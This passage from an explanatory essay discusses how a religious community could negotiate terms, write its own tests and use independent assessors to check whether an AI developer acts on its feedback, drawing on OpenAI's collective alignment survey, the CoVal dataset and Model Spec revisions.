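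The term "group privacy" has two meanings. In mathematics, it is the protection differential privacy gives to several people at once. If each person has a privacy budget of ε, a group of k people has a budget of kε. To protect all 1,000 members of the congregation as strongly as one person at ε = 1, the developer would have to set ε at 0.001. The noise in the count would then have a standard deviation of about 1,400 people, more than the congregation's size. Philosophers and lawyers use the term for a group's interest in controlling what others can infer about it, which noise can protect only by making the total useless.

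The smoker gains nothing by staying out of the study, but if all the members of a congregation refuse, nobody has a figure to misuse. Each member can correctly think that her own answer makes almost no difference, even though a thousand such answers create the finding. Individual consent is therefore not enough, and the community needs a way to decide together whether to take part and on what terms.

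### Terms to settle before anyone answers

The congregation could ask for five conditions, which a licence of the kind described earlier would make enforceable.

| Condition | What the congregation might write | How it could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purposes | Only to improve answers to Muslims with religious doubts; no advertising, political campaigning or risk scores | From the developer's internal records |
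| Limits on detail | One figure for all members, to the nearest 10%; nothing by branch, age or sex | The developer cites a finer figure |
| Veto on publication | No figure goes public without the trustee's consent | The figure appears |
| Duty to answer | A written reply to each recommendation within 90 days | A reply is late or gives no reason |
| Payment | A fixed fee for members' time, whatever they answer | The money does not arrive |

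The purposes have to be narrow, because "research" or "improving our services" would cover almost anything a company does. Limits on detail make the developer's results somewhat less accurate. For example, rounding 26% to 30% lowers the reward gap in favour of the second answer from 1.05 to 0.85.

If the congregation publishes nine results but vetoes publication of the tenth, people will guess what the tenth contains. The trustee should therefore decide what to publish before anyone counts the answers. But if everything stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether the developer followed the advice. A reasonable compromise is to keep the figures private and publish the recommendations and the developer's replies.

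Each reply should state whether the developer has adopted, altered or declined the recommendation, and why. If the recommendation was adopted, the reply should quote the rule that changed. The developer should also show members the new wording before it takes effect, because even a sincere developer can misunderstand a recommendation.

### What OpenAI did with the views of 1,000 people

OpenAI has given an unusually detailed account of what it did with public feedback on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said the company wanted much broader input. In August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain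 their choices in their own language.

Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, OpenAI had used a model to write four possible answers that reflected different opinions. Participants ranked the answers, explained their ranking, and rated criteria that a good answer might meet, all without reading the Spec.

OpenAI then gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

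The 80% is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. Ranking the answers with the same model but without the Spec would show how much.

The team tried two methods of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, and a model checked them against participants' explanations. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed.

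Staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the survey could not reveal. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the announcement, describes one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that a model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | The old wording, which allowed "general persuasive political content", was unclear |
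| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Declined | It could enable individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI already intended to allow it, but safeguards needed more work |

Many participants favoured tailored political content. OpenAI declined to allow it, which went against participants' views but gave communities some protection from misuse of their totals. A campaign that knew the smallest branch's views could use tailored messages to influence its members. The wording OpenAI adopted forbids content that exploits the particular characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them. The rule applies only to OpenAI's models, so the campaign could use another company's.

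Participants had no vote on any of this, and OpenAI did not check the final proposals with them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can suggest a change and that a broad group from different departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several things they consider.

### The reasons behind the rankings

OpenAI also released data from the study, so outsiders can look for things it missed. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides 986 prompts, with about 15,000 criteria for judging answers. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and many wrote their own. The full version includes criteria that contradict each other, while a shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt.

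An answer's score in the full version is the sum, over the criteria it meets, of

(average rating) × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

divided by the highest score that any answer could achieve. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average adds 5 × 2 = 10 before the division. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated at 10 also adds 10, since nobody else saw it. The formula therefore gives a single person with a strong opinion considerable influence.

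To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the study, to rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking more often, on about three quarters of pairs. Large differences in score were more reliable than small ones, which meant little.

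CoVal-core, the shorter version, can omit criteria that matter to a religious community. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full data, one criterion asks the model to include relevant Islamic context, and another asks it to leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it. CoVal-core contains neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among participants. A developer that trained only on CoVal-core would not see that participants had disagreed about whether to include religious content.

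### Whether an adopted change lasts

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's summary of the changes, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), mentions none to the rule on political content. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same red-line principles. The clarification that came from the public has therefore probably survived, but a community can confirm this only by reading the new rule.

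Other parts of the Spec changed more. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance, and Mowshowitz objects that this included "love humanity" and "be curious", which he doesn't consider matters of style. A community's advice about a model's tone could disappear in the same way. A rule can also stay in the document but become easier to override. The new version moved the section on controlling side effects from root level, which users can't override, to user level, which they can. After each update, a community should check both the wording of its rule and who can override it. OpenAI makes this easier by publishing dated versions.

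A rule in the Spec also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, which usually describes behaviour the company expects them to reach within about three months. OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios, Model Spec Evals, to measure the gap. These tests compare a model's behaviour with OpenAI's own rules, so they can't show whether the rules reflect what a community asked for.

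### Tests that the community writes

A community can write its own tests and run them before and after the developer trains on its feedback. The congregation could do this as follows:

1. Before handing over any feedback, members write several hundred prompts from people like the doubting Muslim, with criteria for a good answer to each, such as asking about his safety first.
2. They leave a sealed copy with a lawyer, so they can later prove that they did not change the tests to suit the result.
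3. They put each prompt to the current model several times, because its answers vary, and save the answers in case the developer withdraws that version.
4. After training, they repeat the test on the new model from ordinary accounts, so the developer can't easily give the testers a special version.
5. Members grade all the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

The developer should not see the prompts beforehand, because it could train the model to pass them without changing how it answers other doubters. Once the congregation has run the prompts, they may be in the developer's logs, so members need some new ones each time.

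CoVal shows that such criteria can distinguish between broadly similar answers. When a parent asked for help talking to a child "about our beliefs on being gay", two GPT-5 models gave much the same advice, but only one met the criterion of encouraging the parent to express unconditional love. A community that grades each criterion separately can see which of its requests have changed the answers.

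A better score still doesn't prove that the developer used the feedback, because models change between versions for many reasons. Suppose the congregation's 400 prompts give these results:

| Model | Answers that pass |
|---|---|
| Before training | 40% |
| After training, with the congregation's feedback | 60% |
| After the same training, without that feedback | 55% |

Only 5 of the 20 points come from the feedback. Huang and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The comparison also needs enough prompts. If the last two models get different results on a quarter of the 400 prompts, a five-point lead means 60 prompts favour the model with the feedback and 40 favour the other. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 20. With only 100 prompts, the split would be 15 to 10, which is too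 close to rule out chance.

The congregation can't train the comparison model itself, and the developer may object to the cost of training a large model twice. The developer can reduce the cost by repeating only the last stage of training, or by putting the feedback in a separate adapter that can be switched off for the comparison. Either way, members have to trust the developer's word that the two models differ only in the feedback. Testing a model's answers also can't show whether the marketing department has read the results.

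### Assessors inside the company

Someone with access to the developer's records could check both points. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight*, reports that Anthropic has given six researchers from the evaluator METR employee-level access and cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026).

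OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire the following month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These assessors mainly study how models behave and what dangers they might pose, so a community would have to persuade the developer to include its feedback in their assessments. The assessors could then check which training runs used the feedback, which staff opened the files, and whether the comparison model had the same training.

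Redactions could still remove the answer, since a company may regard its training data as confidential. The community could ask the developer to agree beforehand that the assessor may always publish one sentence stating whether the developer kept to the permitted purposes, went beyond them, or gave the assessor too little access to tell. The assessor should also be free to say when a redaction affects its conclusions. Delays should be limited too, because a report can't help correct a model that the developer has already replaced.

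The community may not trust these assessors any more than it trusts the developer. Landemore and Tang's objection to evaluators hired by the company also applies here, even if the company has no veto. A trustee could nominate one of the assessors or pay someone to review their work.

### Does consultation only justify what the developer has decided?

A developer can consult the public, change very little, and then cite the consultation as support for its rules. This is close to what Ashwin and colleagues call "participation-washing".

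OpenAI's survey gives critics some reason to suspect this. The company chose the prompts and interpreted the answers. The political-content change clarified an existing principle, and OpenAI kept its own position on tailored political content. It can now say that people largely agree with its Spec. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) points out that the provider, not the people surveyed, still makes the final decision. In the Spec's October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) states that humanity should control how AI behaviour is shaped, but reserves the highest level of rules for itself.

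In OpenAI's defence, critics can make this case because the company published its data and explained why it rejected popular proposals. It also lists legitimacy as a limitation of the survey because people may find the automated steps hard to understand.

Developers also have good reasons not to let such surveys bind them. A community might ask for something illegal in a country where the model operates, or overlook a danger that only appears at scale. OpenAI notes that its survey recorded individual preferences on specific prompts, which may not reflect wider effects such as mass, targeted political persuasion.

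Communities can also make demands that conflict. For the parent's question about being gay, one of CoVal's criteria is that the model should affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. A conservative congregation and an association of gay Muslims could not both have a binding say on that criterion. Even within the invented congregation, a 74% majority could outvote the other 26% and forbid a model to help anyone tell their family that they have left Islam. That rule would also affect people who had never belonged to the congregation.

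These are good reasons for a developer to keep the right to refuse, but not for it to choose all the questions or leave recommendations unanswered. The developer can agree beforehand to adopt every community recommendation unless it breaks the law, violates a published safety rule or harms another group. It can also let an outsider settle disputes about those exceptions.

The developer should also tell the community which rules it is willing to change. OpenAI says public input is less likely to change rules at the higher levels of the Spec, so a community should ask which level its question falls under before members spend time on it. Some conflicts would disappear if different communities could have different defaults, which OpenAI mentions as possible future work. The congregation's own app could then follow its members' rule without imposing it on others, though doubters who use that app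 would still need a way to get other advice.
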